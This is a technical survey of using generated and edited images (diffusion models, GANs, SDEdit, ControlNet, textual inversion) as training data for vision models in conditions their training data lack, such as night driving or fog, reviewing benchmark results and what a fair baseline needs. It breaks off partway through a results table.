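# Training data from image generators for conditions a vision model has not seen

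## Why models fail in conditions missing from their training data, and what image generators offer

A vision model learns to label images from examples, and its accuracy drops when it is used on images that differ from those examples, for instance because they were taken in different weather, with a different camera or on another hospital's scanner. One remedy is for engineers to make pictures of the missing conditions with a generative model, which has learned to produce new images, and add them to the vision model's training set. In this report, "generated images" are those made by a generative model, and "simulated images" are those rendered by a graphics engine.

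A driving model trained on photos from clear days can perform poorly at night. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) measured this in *ACDC* for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a street photo to a class such as road, car or person. The standard score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either one covers, computed for each class and then averaged. DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, scored 25.0% on Swiss night photos after training on Cityscapes, a collection of street photos from clear days. The same architecture trained on 400 labelled night photos scored 59.2%.

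Darkness probably does not account for all of those 34 points. A DeepLabv3+ trained on foggy daytime photos from the Swiss collection scored 40.7 at night, and one trained on rainy photos scored 46.0, though neither saw any night images in training. Unlike Cityscapes, those photos share a camera model and a country with the night set. The night set therefore differs from Cityscapes in more than darkness, and a generator that only darkened Cityscapes photos would reproduce only some of the differences.

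Models have since improved a great deal, but night is still the hard case. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that again used only Cityscapes as labelled data, but was built on frozen features from CLIP and DINOv2, two models pretrained on very large image collections (CLIP by matching images to captions). It scored 83.7 in fog and 57.9 at night.

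### New appearance or new meaning

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. One example in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is training data without night driving. The target condition is whatever the model will face that its training data lack, such as a type of weather, a place, a background, a viewpoint, a camera or a scanner.

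Under covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes while the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same, where x is an image and y is its label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The change from day to night is also covariate shift, since a car is still a car after dark. Under concept shift, the labelling rule changes, as when two hospitals grade the same tissue differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that concept shift requires further learning from new information, such as new labelled examples. A generator cannot supply that information by itself, because if it labels new images by the old rule, it only produces more examples of that rule.

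*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift fails when training and target inputs do not overlap. A night photo has probability zero in a daytime-only collection, so there is no daytime p(y | x) to compare with the night-time one. In practice, people ask instead whether a competent annotator would label the same scene the same way, but even this test is less reliable in the dark. ACDC's annotators left ambiguous regions of a night photo blank, then filled in many of them by consulting the video and a daytime photo of the same spot, so some labels record things that nobody could make out in the night image alone.

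A shift can also change the mix of labels. In *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) give the example of moving from indoor to outdoor distance estimation, where the labels (distance maps) look different. Their generator makes new images to match existing labels, so it cannot provide the outdoor maps.

### How a generator produces an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's guesses and adjusting the generator to make those guesses wrong. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. If p(x) is the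 density of real images and g(x) that of generated ones, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)). The optimum is where g equals p, and the best discriminator then outputs one half for every image.

A basic GAN needs only unlabelled images of the kind it is to produce, so even a perfect GAN trained on clear days would generate only more clear days. Real GANs also tend to map many different random inputs to the same picture, a failure called mode collapse. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists mode collapse, unstable training and weak control over content among the limitations that diffusion models ease.

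A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In the formulation of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), a training step takes a real image x₀, picks a noise level t, and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last level. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts ε, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To produce an image, the procedure starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, usually adds back a smaller amount of new noise, and repeats. The original method needed hundreds or thousands of steps; Li and colleagues used 25 with a later sampler. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) made the process require much less computation by running it on a compressed version of the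 image, which a separate decoder expands at the end. Like a GAN, a basic diffusion model needs images but no labels for training.

A text-to-image model is trained on pairs of images and captions. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network uses at every step, so the same starting noise produces different pictures for "a street at noon" and "a street at night". A sampling setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt affects the image. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, trained an open model on 168 million public images, each with a paragraph-long caption written by another model. Their network is a diffusion transformer trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image. Most leading systems now use this combination. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) used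 137 million pairs, and *Lens* (2026) used 800 million. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) used 374 million examples, including about 48 million images produced by another generator.

### Where the generator's own knowledge comes from

A generator can learn from the vision model's own training set or from other data. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) uses P for the training distribution, P_T for the target distribution, and Q for the distribution of the generated data. A generator fitted to the available data gives Q ≈ P. It fills in between known examples, which may help where data are scarce. A missing condition requires Q ≈ P_T, which a generator trained only on images of clear days cannot achieve for night scenes.

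The hundreds of millions of captioned web photos used to pretrain a generator surely include many streets after dark, and the generator can combine what it learned from them with the layout of a Cityscapes street. The gain then comes indirectly from real night photos. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) object that methods claiming to work without target data often use real images from elsewhere, which is sensible engineering but makes scientific comparisons less clear. Their objection concerns real images used directly, such as ImageNet photos as a source of styles, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to a web-trained generator. It also applies to the CLIP and DINOv2 features that Bai and colleagues used, which bring information from web data into the vision model without any generated images.

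It is hard to tell how much outside knowledge a generator holds because, as Zeng and colleagues note, many leading models have public weights but undisclosed training data. Gaps in that knowledge tend to show up only when the model is used. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open text-to-image model, draws airplanes and cats well, but Li and colleagues report that such a model often fails on "Sage Thrasher", a species of bird, or "lymphocyte", a white blood cell. The usual fix is to fine-tune the generator on some real examples, which is possible only if those examples are available.

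### Three levels of knowledge about the target condition

Sometimes the user knows only that conditions will differ, a setting researchers call domain generalization. A generator can then only add variety, but that variety need not be random. Yeo and colleagues represented a prompt as a set of adjustable vectors and tuned them to produce images that raised the vision model's error, using a distance map or an object mask to keep each image consistent with its label. After fine-tuning on such images, a network that estimates distance at every pixel had an average error of 4.36 on artificially corrupted photos, against 4.93 for a control fine-tuned on the original data alone. On Waterbirds, a bird-classification test with misleading backgrounds, the tuned prompts produced images unlike the target, and with larger generated sets they did worse than the single-word prompt "nature".

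Often the user can at least name the condition, and a text-to-image model, unlike a plain GAN, can act on a word such as "fog". Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe a method called CLOUDS in which a language model writes descriptions of traffic scenes, Stable Diffusion generates images from them, and a second copy of the segmentation network supplies provisional labels. Words give only imprecise control, however. In the experiments of Yeo and colleagues, "fog" alone produced only a mild fog, and adding the error-raising search made the images properly foggy. Their generator failed altogether on sensor noise, partly because "noise" has too many meanings.

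In the richest of the three cases, unlabelled images from the target condition are available. This is common because photographing is far cheaper than labelling. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) describes the Dark Zurich collection, which has 2,416 unlabelled night photos for training and only 201 labelled ones, which come from separate drives kept for validation and testing. Such images can be used to fine-tune a generator or steer it. Yeo and colleagues averaged the CLIP features of the target images and steered the generated ones towards that average. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, they used 64 unlabelled images from each of four groups (two new locations, day and night). Accuracy at those locations was 84.0 percent, against 72.9 percent with generic prompts. Part of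 the difference is due to the error-raising search, which they ran at the same time, so the 11-point gain cannot be credited to the 256 photos alone.

Unlabelled target images can also be used without a generator, which is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight such methods on ACDC, and most did no better than the unadapted network's 38.0. The best reached 45.7, slightly less than the 47.1 of the same architecture trained on 100 labelled ACDC images. Later methods are stronger. On Nighttime Driving, a small test set of 50 coarsely labelled photos, *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) scored 44.9 without night images in training, and *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) scored 59.3 with unlabelled ones. The two used different networks and are three years apart, so the gap between their scores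 doesn't isolate the effect of training on unlabelled night images either.

### The recurring test sets

Most classification experiments start from ImageNet, a collection of web photos in 1,000 everyday categories, and test on one of its variants. PACS and DomainNet are used for leave-one-out tests, in which a model is trained on some styles and tested on another.

| Test set | What changes |
|---|---|
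| ImageNet-V2 | New photos gathered by repeating the original procedure; no deliberate change |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings replace photos |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photos chosen because a standard network got them wrong |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather effects and compression applied digitally to the original test photos |
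| PACS | Photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch, with seven classes |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to clip art and quick doodles, with 345 classes |
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow on Swiss roads, with a label for each pixel |

These benchmarks test different abilities. A prompt can ask for a sketch or a cartoon, and generators trained on web images have had many examples of both, so ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, PACS and DomainNet suit them well. But no word describes how ImageNet-V2 differs from ImageNet, or what the photos in ImageNet-A have in common. Success on drawings is therefore weak evidence that generated images will help with a new camera or a foggy road.

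### What a fair comparison needs

The real-data baseline is the same vision model trained only on real images, and it must be trained for as many steps as the model trained with generated images. Li and colleagues generate five images for every real one. If a study appends that many to the real data, each pass through the data becomes six times as long, and a baseline that makes the same number of passes gets only a sixth of the updates. A study can avoid this by randomly replacing real images with generated ones, or by giving the baseline the same fine-tuning without new data, as Yeo and colleagues do.

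The baseline also needs ordinary augmentation, including crops, flips, colour changes, and standard recipes such as RandAugment (random sequences of simple edits) or CutMix (pasting a patch of one photo into another). These take almost no extra effort or compute, and without them generated images get credit for variety that simple edits could have supplied. The vision model should also be a current one, because a gain on a weak network may shrink on a model whose web-pretrained features already contain some of the same knowledge.

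The comparison should include real images of the target condition where they exist and, for a web-trained generator, relevant real photos retrieved from the web. Results on the original condition also matter. Sakaridis and colleagues found that adding ACDC's real images to Cityscapes slightly improved a strong network's score on clear days, from 80.4 to 81.2. In the distance-estimation experiment, the error-raising generated images slightly increased the error on clean photos, from 2.35 to 2.49.

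Labelled photos of the target conditions are the hardest alternative for generated images to match, and they take the most work to produce. An ACDC photo took 3.3 hours to annotate on average, so the 400 night photos used to obtain the score of 59.2 would have taken roughly 1,300 hours, not counting the driving needed to collect them.

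## Training images generated from text descriptions

Images generated from text need no annotator for image classification, because each image's label is the class named in its prompt. The user lists the classes, writes one or more prompts for each, and samples images from a text-to-image model. The user then trains a classifier on these images, alone or together with real ones, and tests it on real photos.

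A prompt can be just the class name or a template with slots. *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) uses slots for the subtype, pose, scene, camera angle and lighting, so one prompt might describe a tree frog in a forest clearing, seen from a low angle. Its word lists allow more than 100,000 prompts per class. A slot can also hold a target condition, such as a wet road after rain, which is one of the paper's 14 scenes.

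Some generated images don't match their labels. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for a "papillon", which is a dog breed in ImageNet, and got butterflies. Adding the definition from WordNet, a lexical database, to the prompt largely fixed this. When their prompts placed each class in a random scene, some images lacked the object. Ambiguous names still cause errors in newer systems. Khan and colleagues, using a generator from late 2025, occasionally got a bull for "bullfrog" until they added scientific names to the prompts.

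### Early results on ImageNet

Sariyildiz and colleagues tested how far generated images could replace ImageNet. They generated as many images per class as ImageNet has and trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch. On a subset of 100 classes, the network trained on images prompted with class names alone reached 43.1% accuracy on real photos, against 87.4% for the same network trained on real images. Lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2, which makes the images more varied, raised accuracy to 63.5%. Using fifty times as many images and adding definitions to the prompts raised it to 73.3%. On all 1,000 classes, their best network reached 42.9%, against 76.1% for a standard ResNet-50 trained on the real photos.

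The network's features were better than these scores suggest. When the features were frozen and only a new final layer was trained on real ImageNet photos, accuracy was 70.4. On ten other classification datasets, again with a final layer trained on real photos, the average was 68.4, compared with 65.7 for the standard ResNet-50. Some of this advantage presumably comes from the billions of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, since the standard network was trained on only 1.3 million images.

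In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, on ImageNet's training photos, then generated 1.2 million images with short class names as prompts. A ResNet-50 trained only on these images reached 69.2% accuracy, against 73.1% with real photos under the same simple protocol. Images from BigGAN, a leading GAN of 2019, had given less than 43%.

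Adding the 1.2 million images to the real ones raised a ResNet-50 from 76.4 to 78.2. Stronger networks gained less; the best convolutional network they tried went from 82.8 to 83.1. Generating more images didn't help at full resolution. With 4.8 million generated images the ResNet-50's gain was gone, and with 10.8 million the network did 2.7 points worse than on real photos alone. (A later method, Deliberate Practice, generates images that the current classifier is unsure about instead of simply producing more.)

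These are all scores on ImageNet's own validation photos. Fine-tuning on ImageNet also makes the generator's images more like ImageNet's, so the gains are weak evidence that generated images help with conditions missing from the training data.

### Noise, weather and unusual settings

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, compared four models trained on generated images with nine trained on real ones. Two of the four were ordinary classifiers: the ResNet-50 from Sariyildiz and colleagues, and a vision transformer (ViT-B) trained on 16 million images. The third, SynCLR, learned without class labels from 600 million images, generated from prompts that a language model had expanded. Its final layer was fitted to real ImageNet photos, so its results do not test generated data alone. The fourth, SynCLIP, is a CLIP model trained on 371 million generated images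 and their prompts.

One group of tests used ImageNet photos with digitally added damage or weather effects. The table gives accuracy in percent for each model and a similar one trained on real images. SynCLR is paired with MoCo v3, which was trained on 1.2 million unlabelled ImageNet photos.

| Model | Training images | Unaltered | Sensor-like noise | JPEG compression | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
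| ResNet-50 | real | 80 | 56 | 47 | 44 | 59 |
| ResNet-50 | generated | 43 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| ViT-B | real | 77 | 58 | 50 | 46 | 58 |
| ViT-B | generated | 51 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 31 |
| MoCo v3 | real | 77 | 57 | 52 | 46 | 59 |
| SynCLR | generated | 80 | 43 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| CLIP | real | 68 | 44 | 42 | 38 | 51 |
| SynCLIP | generated | 55 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 31 |

The models trained on generated images mostly started with lower accuracy and also lost a larger share of it when the images were altered. Averaged over ten kinds of alteration, the ViT-B trained on real photos kept 70% of its accuracy, while the ViT-B trained on generated images kept 50%. CLIP kept 67% and SynCLIP kept 43%.

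Singh and colleagues suggest that real photo collections already contain noise, blur and compression, which generated images lack. SynCLR's results fit this explanation fairly well. It matched MoCo v3 in fog and on out-of-focus images but fell 12 to 14 points behind on compression and noise. The fog result is less impressive given that DINOv2, trained on about a quarter as many images, all of them real, scored 73 in fog and 67 in snow.

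Adding real photos to the generated images removed the weakness. With the total fixed at 371 million images, a CLIP model trained on a mixture of real and generated images kept 52% of its accuracy on one set of alterations, the same as a model trained only on real photos. The model trained only on generated images kept 31%.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. A ViT-B trained on images generated from class names alone kept 42%, while one trained on images generated from 80 templates originally written for CLIP kept 54%. Those templates include phrases such as "a blurry photo" and "a pixelated photo", so some of the training images may have had the same kinds of damage that the test applied.

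Most models trained on generated images were also more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image, chosen to cause errors. An attack cut the accuracy of the ViT-B trained on real photos to 27% and that of the ViT-B trained on generated images to 9%.

SynCLR, which was trained on generated images, lost less accuracy on objects in unusual settings than DINOv2 and MoCo v3, which were trained on real images. The models were tested on FOCUS, a collection of real photos labelled by time of day, weather and location, including rarities such as an airplane in a forest. On photos with two unusual attributes, SynCLR kept 58% of its accuracy on ordinary photos, while DINOv2 kept 54% and MoCo v3 kept 45%. But SynCLIP, also trained on generated images, kept 54%, less than the 63% kept by CLIP, which was trained on real images.

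In another test, Singh and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds. When they replaced a background typical of the object's class with one from another class, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for the ViT-B trained on generated images and by 7.9 points for the one trained on real photos. But the smaller drop is of little use to a user, because the model trained on generated images was less accurate on both kinds of background, scoring 71.6% on the mismatched ones compared with 79.6% for the other model.

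SynCLIP relied more on shape relative to texture than any other model in the comparison. Relying on shape is often thought to improve robustness, but SynCLIP did poorly on noisy and blurred images. Singh and colleagues note that it may have relied on shape because the generated images had too little variety of texture.

### Gains on drawings, and what they mean for fog or a new camera

The clearest early successes under distribution shift were on drawings and other artistic renditions. In a 100-class experiment by Sariyildiz and colleagues, a network trained on images generated from class names alone, at low guidance, beat one trained on real photos on ImageNet-Sketch (41.8 to 39.1) and ImageNet-R (64.2 to 58.4). On ordinary photos, it scored 24 points lower. With 1,000 classes the advantage disappeared, and the network trained on generated images scored 16.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, against 24.1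 for the standard ResNet-50.

The prompts may explain the 100-class result. Some bare class names, such as "pirate ship", tended to produce illustrations, and adding a definition made the images look more like photographs. With the same generator, guidance scale and number of images, adding definitions raised accuracy on ordinary photos slightly, from 63.5 to 64.8, but lowered the Sketch score from 41.8 to 33.8 and the ImageNet-R score from 64.2 to 51.4. The network trained on images from bare class names probably did well on drawings because its training set happened to contain more of them.

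*MixDiff* (Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation for gains in self-supervised training, which uses no class labels. The main experiments build on SimCLR, a method that makes two randomly altered copies of a photo and trains the network to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different photos apart. MixDiff replaces one of the two copies with a generated variation of the photo. The generator takes the photo's CLIP features as input instead of a text prompt, but the same question about style applies.

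The table shows accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet, with a final layer trained on real photos in every case. ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and places, and VizWiz contains photos taken by blind people.

| Pretraining images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 63.3 | 50.1 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 14.6 | 25.0 |
| Generated | 57.6 | 44.7 | 16.2 | 26.1 | 11.4 | 23.3 |
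| MixDiff | 67.9 | 54.5 | 22.6 | 35.0 | 19.7 | 29.9 |

Training on generated images alone improved results on Sketch and ImageNet-R but worsened them on the other photo collections shown. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues attribute this to how closely those two test sets resemble generator output, which can be abstracted or stylised.

Their own smaller experiments don't fully support that. With 100 classes, pretraining on generated images alone lowered the Sketch score for all three self-supervised methods they tried. SimCLR's score fell from 15.1 to 14.6, but when they switched to another generator, Versatile Diffusion, it rose to 18.2. So whether generated images resemble sketches seems to depend on the generator and, as the "pirate ship" example suggests, on the prompt.

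The results better support a weaker version of the explanation. MixDiff seems to improve recognition generally, with an additional gain on drawings and renditions. It gained 4.4 to 5.0 points on V2, ObjectNet and VizWiz, about the same as its 4.6 points on ordinary ImageNet photos, but 8.5 on Sketch and 11.3 on ImageNet-R. In the 100-class experiments, an ordinary classifier trained on a mixture of real and generated images showed a similar bias, gaining 2.5 points on Sketch and 1.4 on ImageNet-R but losing 1.7 on V2.

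The general improvement came from pairing each photo with its generated variation. When the researchers pooled real and generated images for SimCLR without pairing them, keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy on the 100 classes fell from 66.6% to 63.6%.

Results on VizWiz give a rough idea of what to expect from a worse camera, or at least from worse photos. Many of its images have quality problems, and Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues scored these separately. MixDiff raised accuracy from 18.9 to 23.9 on the flawed photos and from 30.2 to 35.0 on the clean ones. The model recognised objects better in both groups, but flaws in a photo still lowered its accuracy by about 11 points.

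Fog and a new camera therefore need separate tests. A prompt can describe fog, but no phrase describes the particular noise, colours and sharpening of one camera. The SynCLR scores above also come from fog added by software, which may differ from real fog.

### Treating generated images as a separate kind of input

Even with better generators, generated images are still not interchangeable with photos. Khan and colleagues used three leading open generators from late 2025 to imitate CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. They took 17 classifiers that already recognised the real photos and fine-tuned them on the generated images alone. One of them, a ResNet-50, then scored 98.7% on new generated images, but its accuracy on real photos fell from 93.7% to 52.0%.

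A vision transformer kept its accuracy on real photos, which went from 95.0% to 95.1%. Its learning rate, half that used for most of the convolutional networks, may partly explain this. The experiment is also harsher than normal practice, which keeps real photos in the training mix. Still, it shows how much a network can forget while learning images that look like the same ten classes. Newer generators are also not always better sources of training data than older ones.

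In *GMAIL*, Mo and Yun (2025) address this mismatch by giving generated images their own encoder. They start with a CLIP image encoder trained on real photos and make a second version for generated images. For each captioned photo in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the caption. Training then adjusts the second encoder so that the generated image's features are close to those of the real photo and away from those of other photos. A captioning model can then learn from generated images through the second encoder and, in use, receive real photos through the original one.

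The starting model scored 108.4 on CIDEr, which measures how well captions agree with human-written ones. Fine-tuning on generated images raised the score to 115.4 without the alignment and 119.5 with it, close to the 119.8 from fine-tuning on real photos.

That result depends on having a real photo with the same description as each generated image, and there is no such photo for a condition missing from the real data. A user could still learn the alignment from pairs of real and generated daytime images and apply it to generated night scenes. But Mo and Yun tested on standard photo collections, and an encoder aligned on daytime images may not align night images correctly.

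## Editing real training images to add new conditions

A generator working from text alone makes up the layout of each picture and sometimes leaves out the object named in the prompt. Editing starts from a labelled real photo instead. If the edit changes the light or surroundings but leaves the object and its outline in place, the photo's existing label still applies. This is most useful where labelling is slow. For example, an annotator who has spent hours outlining every car in a daytime street photo does not have to repeat the work for a night version. An edited image can also keep details that a generator draws badly from a name alone, such as the markings of a rare bird.

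### How the editing methods work

SDEdit is the simplest method and works with any diffusion model. It starts from a real image mixed with noise, rather than from pure noise, and runs the remaining denoising steps under a new prompt. The edit strength, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise it adds. The photo comes back unchanged at 0, while at 1 almost nothing of it survives and the result depends on the prompt.

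Inpainting protects part of the image with a mask m, which equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. After each denoising step, the procedure overwrites the protected region with the original, noised to the same level:

zₜ ← m · zₜ(original) + (1 − m) · zₜ(generated)

Here z is the compressed image that Stable Diffusion operates on. This usually preserves the object well, and Yeo and colleagues also paste the object's original pixels back at the end. They took the masks from existing segmentation and animal-detection models, so nobody had to draw them.

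ControlNet preserves a photo's layout but not its pixels. It is an extra network that gives the diffusion model a map of the photo's edges, depths or object regions (a segmentation map), and the model fills in new colours and textures. Some results follow the map more closely than others. Yeo and colleagues could train on images made from depth maps, but images made from segmentation maps did not follow the maps accurately enough to be useful.

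With instruction-based editing, the user writes a command such as "make it snow" instead of describing the finished picture. InstructPix2Pix is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and the edited result.

Textual inversion helps with conditions that are hard to describe. It learns a vector from a few example images, and this vector acts as a new word in the prompt. Training adjusts only the vector, not the generator's weights, to reduce the usual noise-prediction error on the examples. The user can then put the new word into a prompt for any of the other methods.

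### One photograph at three edit strengths

Suppose the photo shows a dog on a lawn by day, its label is "dog", and the new prompt asks for a dog at night. SDEdit at a strength of about 0.3 adds only enough noise to hide fine detail, so the edited image keeps the dog's pose and outline and the large areas of colour, including the bright sky. The label remains correct, but the picture still looks as if it was taken by day.

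At about 0.5, the generator redraws the fur, the face and the grass but keeps the photo's composition. The scene can now become noticeably darker. The animal is still a dog, but its face may change.

At strengths of 0.75 and above, little more than the rough arrangement of light and dark shapes remains. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) used 0.75 throughout *Not Just Pretty Pictures* and noticed that some edited dogs changed breed and some houses changed structure. Their classes were broad, so "dog" was still correct. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds, so the same edit would make the label wrong there. The highest safe strength therefore depends on how specific the labels are. Labels for individual pixels fail at even lower strengths, because they become wrong as soon as an outline moves.

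A mask allows much stronger edits, but it protects only the part of the image it covers. Yeo and colleagues used masks to keep the animals in their wildlife photos intact and redrew the rest at strength 0.8. In early attempts, the generator sometimes put an elephant next to a giraffe, or added an animal to an empty scene labeled "background".

### Comparing the methods on the same tests

Yuan and colleagues compared these methods by training a classifier on one style of image and testing it on the others, a set-up called single-domain generalization. They used PACS, DomainNet, OfficeHome and NICO++. OfficeHome contains art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photos of 65 kinds of everyday object. NICO++ contains photos of 60 classes in six settings, such as autumn, dim light and water.

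Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced one edited version of each training image per test style, or three versions for PACS and OfficeHome and five for the other datasets. The researchers chose the generator's settings by looking at a few outputs, without checking classifier accuracy. Each training step used a batch of original images plus one edited version of each.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50, with prompts that name only the style and the class. For each test, the second row gives the highest accuracy among ten earlier augmentation methods.

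| Added to the real images | PACS | OfficeHome | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Best earlier augmentation | 68.9 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| InstructPix2Pix edits | 66.8 | 62.3 | 70.3 | 27.7 |
| ControlNet edits | 74.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 30.0 |
| SDEdit edits | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 |
| Images from text only | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| Retrieved web images | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

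SDEdit beat the best earlier augmentation on all four tests, but generating images without the original photo worked better still. Yuan and colleagues suggest that starting from the photo can be too constraining. A child's drawing of an elephant has different outlines from a photo of one, so an edit that keeps the outlines doesn't fully turn the photo into a drawing. Editing is also best at preserving a photo's layout, which matters little in these tests because the classifier outputs only one word per image.

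NICO++ is the closest of the four to a change of weather or place, and the gains on it were small. They grew when a language model wrote fuller scene descriptions, which raised SDEdit to 73.7, probably because a label like "rock" barely describes a setting. That is the best score on NICO++, but it doesn't prove that editing works better there than text-only generation, which Yuan and colleagues did not try with those prompts on this test.

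The choice of method affected accuracy most. On PACS, accuracy ranged from 66.8 to 83.7 across methods, but only from 75.7 to 77.9 across four ways of writing the SDEdit prompts. Using CLIP to discard the images that matched their prompts worst did not consistently help.

SDEdit's lead over earlier augmentation fell from 7.5 points to 4.5 with a stronger network, ConvNeXt-L, which has 198 million parameters. That network scored 69.4 on PACS without augmentation, 80.3 with the best earlier method and 84.8 with SDEdit.

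For noise, blur and compression, methods that need less computation did better. On a digitally damaged version of CIFAR-10, SDEdit raised accuracy from 73.6% to 75.1%, while PixMix, which blends photos with fractals and similar patterns, reached 78.6%. Editing is also slower, taking about half a second per image, or four hours on one GPU for PACS, though the edited images can be reused.

Yuan and colleagues also tried textual inversion on images very different from ordinary web photos. It did not produce realistic tissue slides, and it distorted pictures of cells. For photos of wheat fields, it generated plants of the wrong species. The generator's training data did contain wheat, but photographed from other angles.

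### Steering edits towards a particular target

DA-Fusion (2023), one of the first diffusion-based augmentation methods, is meant to add variety within a class. It uses textual inversion to learn a word for each class from a few labelled images, then varies the real images with SDEdit. *Domain Gap Embeddings for Generative Dataset Augmentation* (Wang, Chung and colleagues) used it as a baseline for moving from photos to paintings. By FID, a distance between two sets of images, DA-Fusion's output was farther from real paintings (40.2) than the unedited photos were (31.0).

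ALIA, also from 2023, used text descriptions of the target to guide its edits. As Yeo and colleagues describe it, one model captions example images from the target, GPT-4 condenses the captions into a few descriptions that mention no class, and SDEdit or InstructPix2Pix edits the training photos to match. For wildlife cameras it produced four prompts, including one that placed the animal in a dark forest. ALIA used low edit strengths, 0.3 for Waterbirds and 0.5 for the wildlife photos. It does not revise its prompts if the resulting images look unlike the target or fail to help the classifier.

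The error-raising search of Yeo and colleagues supplies both kinds of feedback. It adjusts the prompt to minimise

D(x̃, target) − L(f(x̃), y)

where x̃ is the edited image, y its label, f the vision model and L that model's error. D is the distance from the target in CLIP's features. The search has to compute gradients through every denoising step, so they used only five steps while searching.

The easiest way to raise a model's error is to make the label false, which is why the search added extra elephants. For the wildlife photos, Yeo and colleagues fixed this by searching for images that raise the classifier's uncertainty instead of its error. An elephant beside a giraffe tends to make the classifier confident of "elephant", so adding one no longer helps the search. For distance estimation, they stopped the search early or used SDEdit to keep the image closer to the original.

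The feedback made each generated image more useful. Cutting the number of added wildlife images from 2,224 to 556 lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percent with the error-raising prompts and by 9 percent with ALIA's. But images tuned for one network did not always suit another. A vision transformer scored 72.6 with images tuned for a ResNet-50, 73.1 with images from generic prompts, and 77.2 with images tuned for itself. The ResNet-50, however, did equally well with either tuned set.

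In distance estimation, adding SDEdit reduced the average error on digitally corrupted photos from 4.36 to 4.20. Style augmentation, which restyles the training photos without a diffusion model, reduced it to 4.15. With a stronger network, the gap was larger, with errors of 2.80 for style augmentation and 3.35 for SDEdit on a different scale. SDEdit did slightly better on Replica, a separate collection of indoor scenes, with an error of 4.96 against 5.16 for style augmentation. The error-raising search therefore helped, but the simpler style augmentation did at least as well on digital corruptions.

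Wang and colleagues avoid prompts and searches altogether. They compute the average CLIP features of some target images and subtract the average for some training images. The difference Δz represents the change in condition. They then add it to the features z of each training photo:

new image = G(z + C · Δz + ε)

G is Stable UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts CLIP image features. ε is a little random noise for variety, and C scales the change. C averaged between 1.0 and 1.5 in most of the experiments. When the two groups differed in eyeglasses, setting C to 2 put two pairs on one face. A ControlNet can keep the layout fixed. During training, the method skips any generated image that the current classifier gets wrong with more than 90% confidence.

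The next table gives accuracy in percent for two kinds of change. In the first, the labelled data are photos and the test images are paintings or sketches from DomainNet. In the second, the labelled data are satellite images from 2002–12 and the test images date from 2016–17. DATUM fine-tunes a generator on target images.

| Method | Painting | Sketch | Asia | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
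| Base model | 34.6 | 24.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 74.4 |
| RandAugment | 37.2 | 26.3 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 74.3 |
| DA-Fusion | 39.6 | 28.3 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
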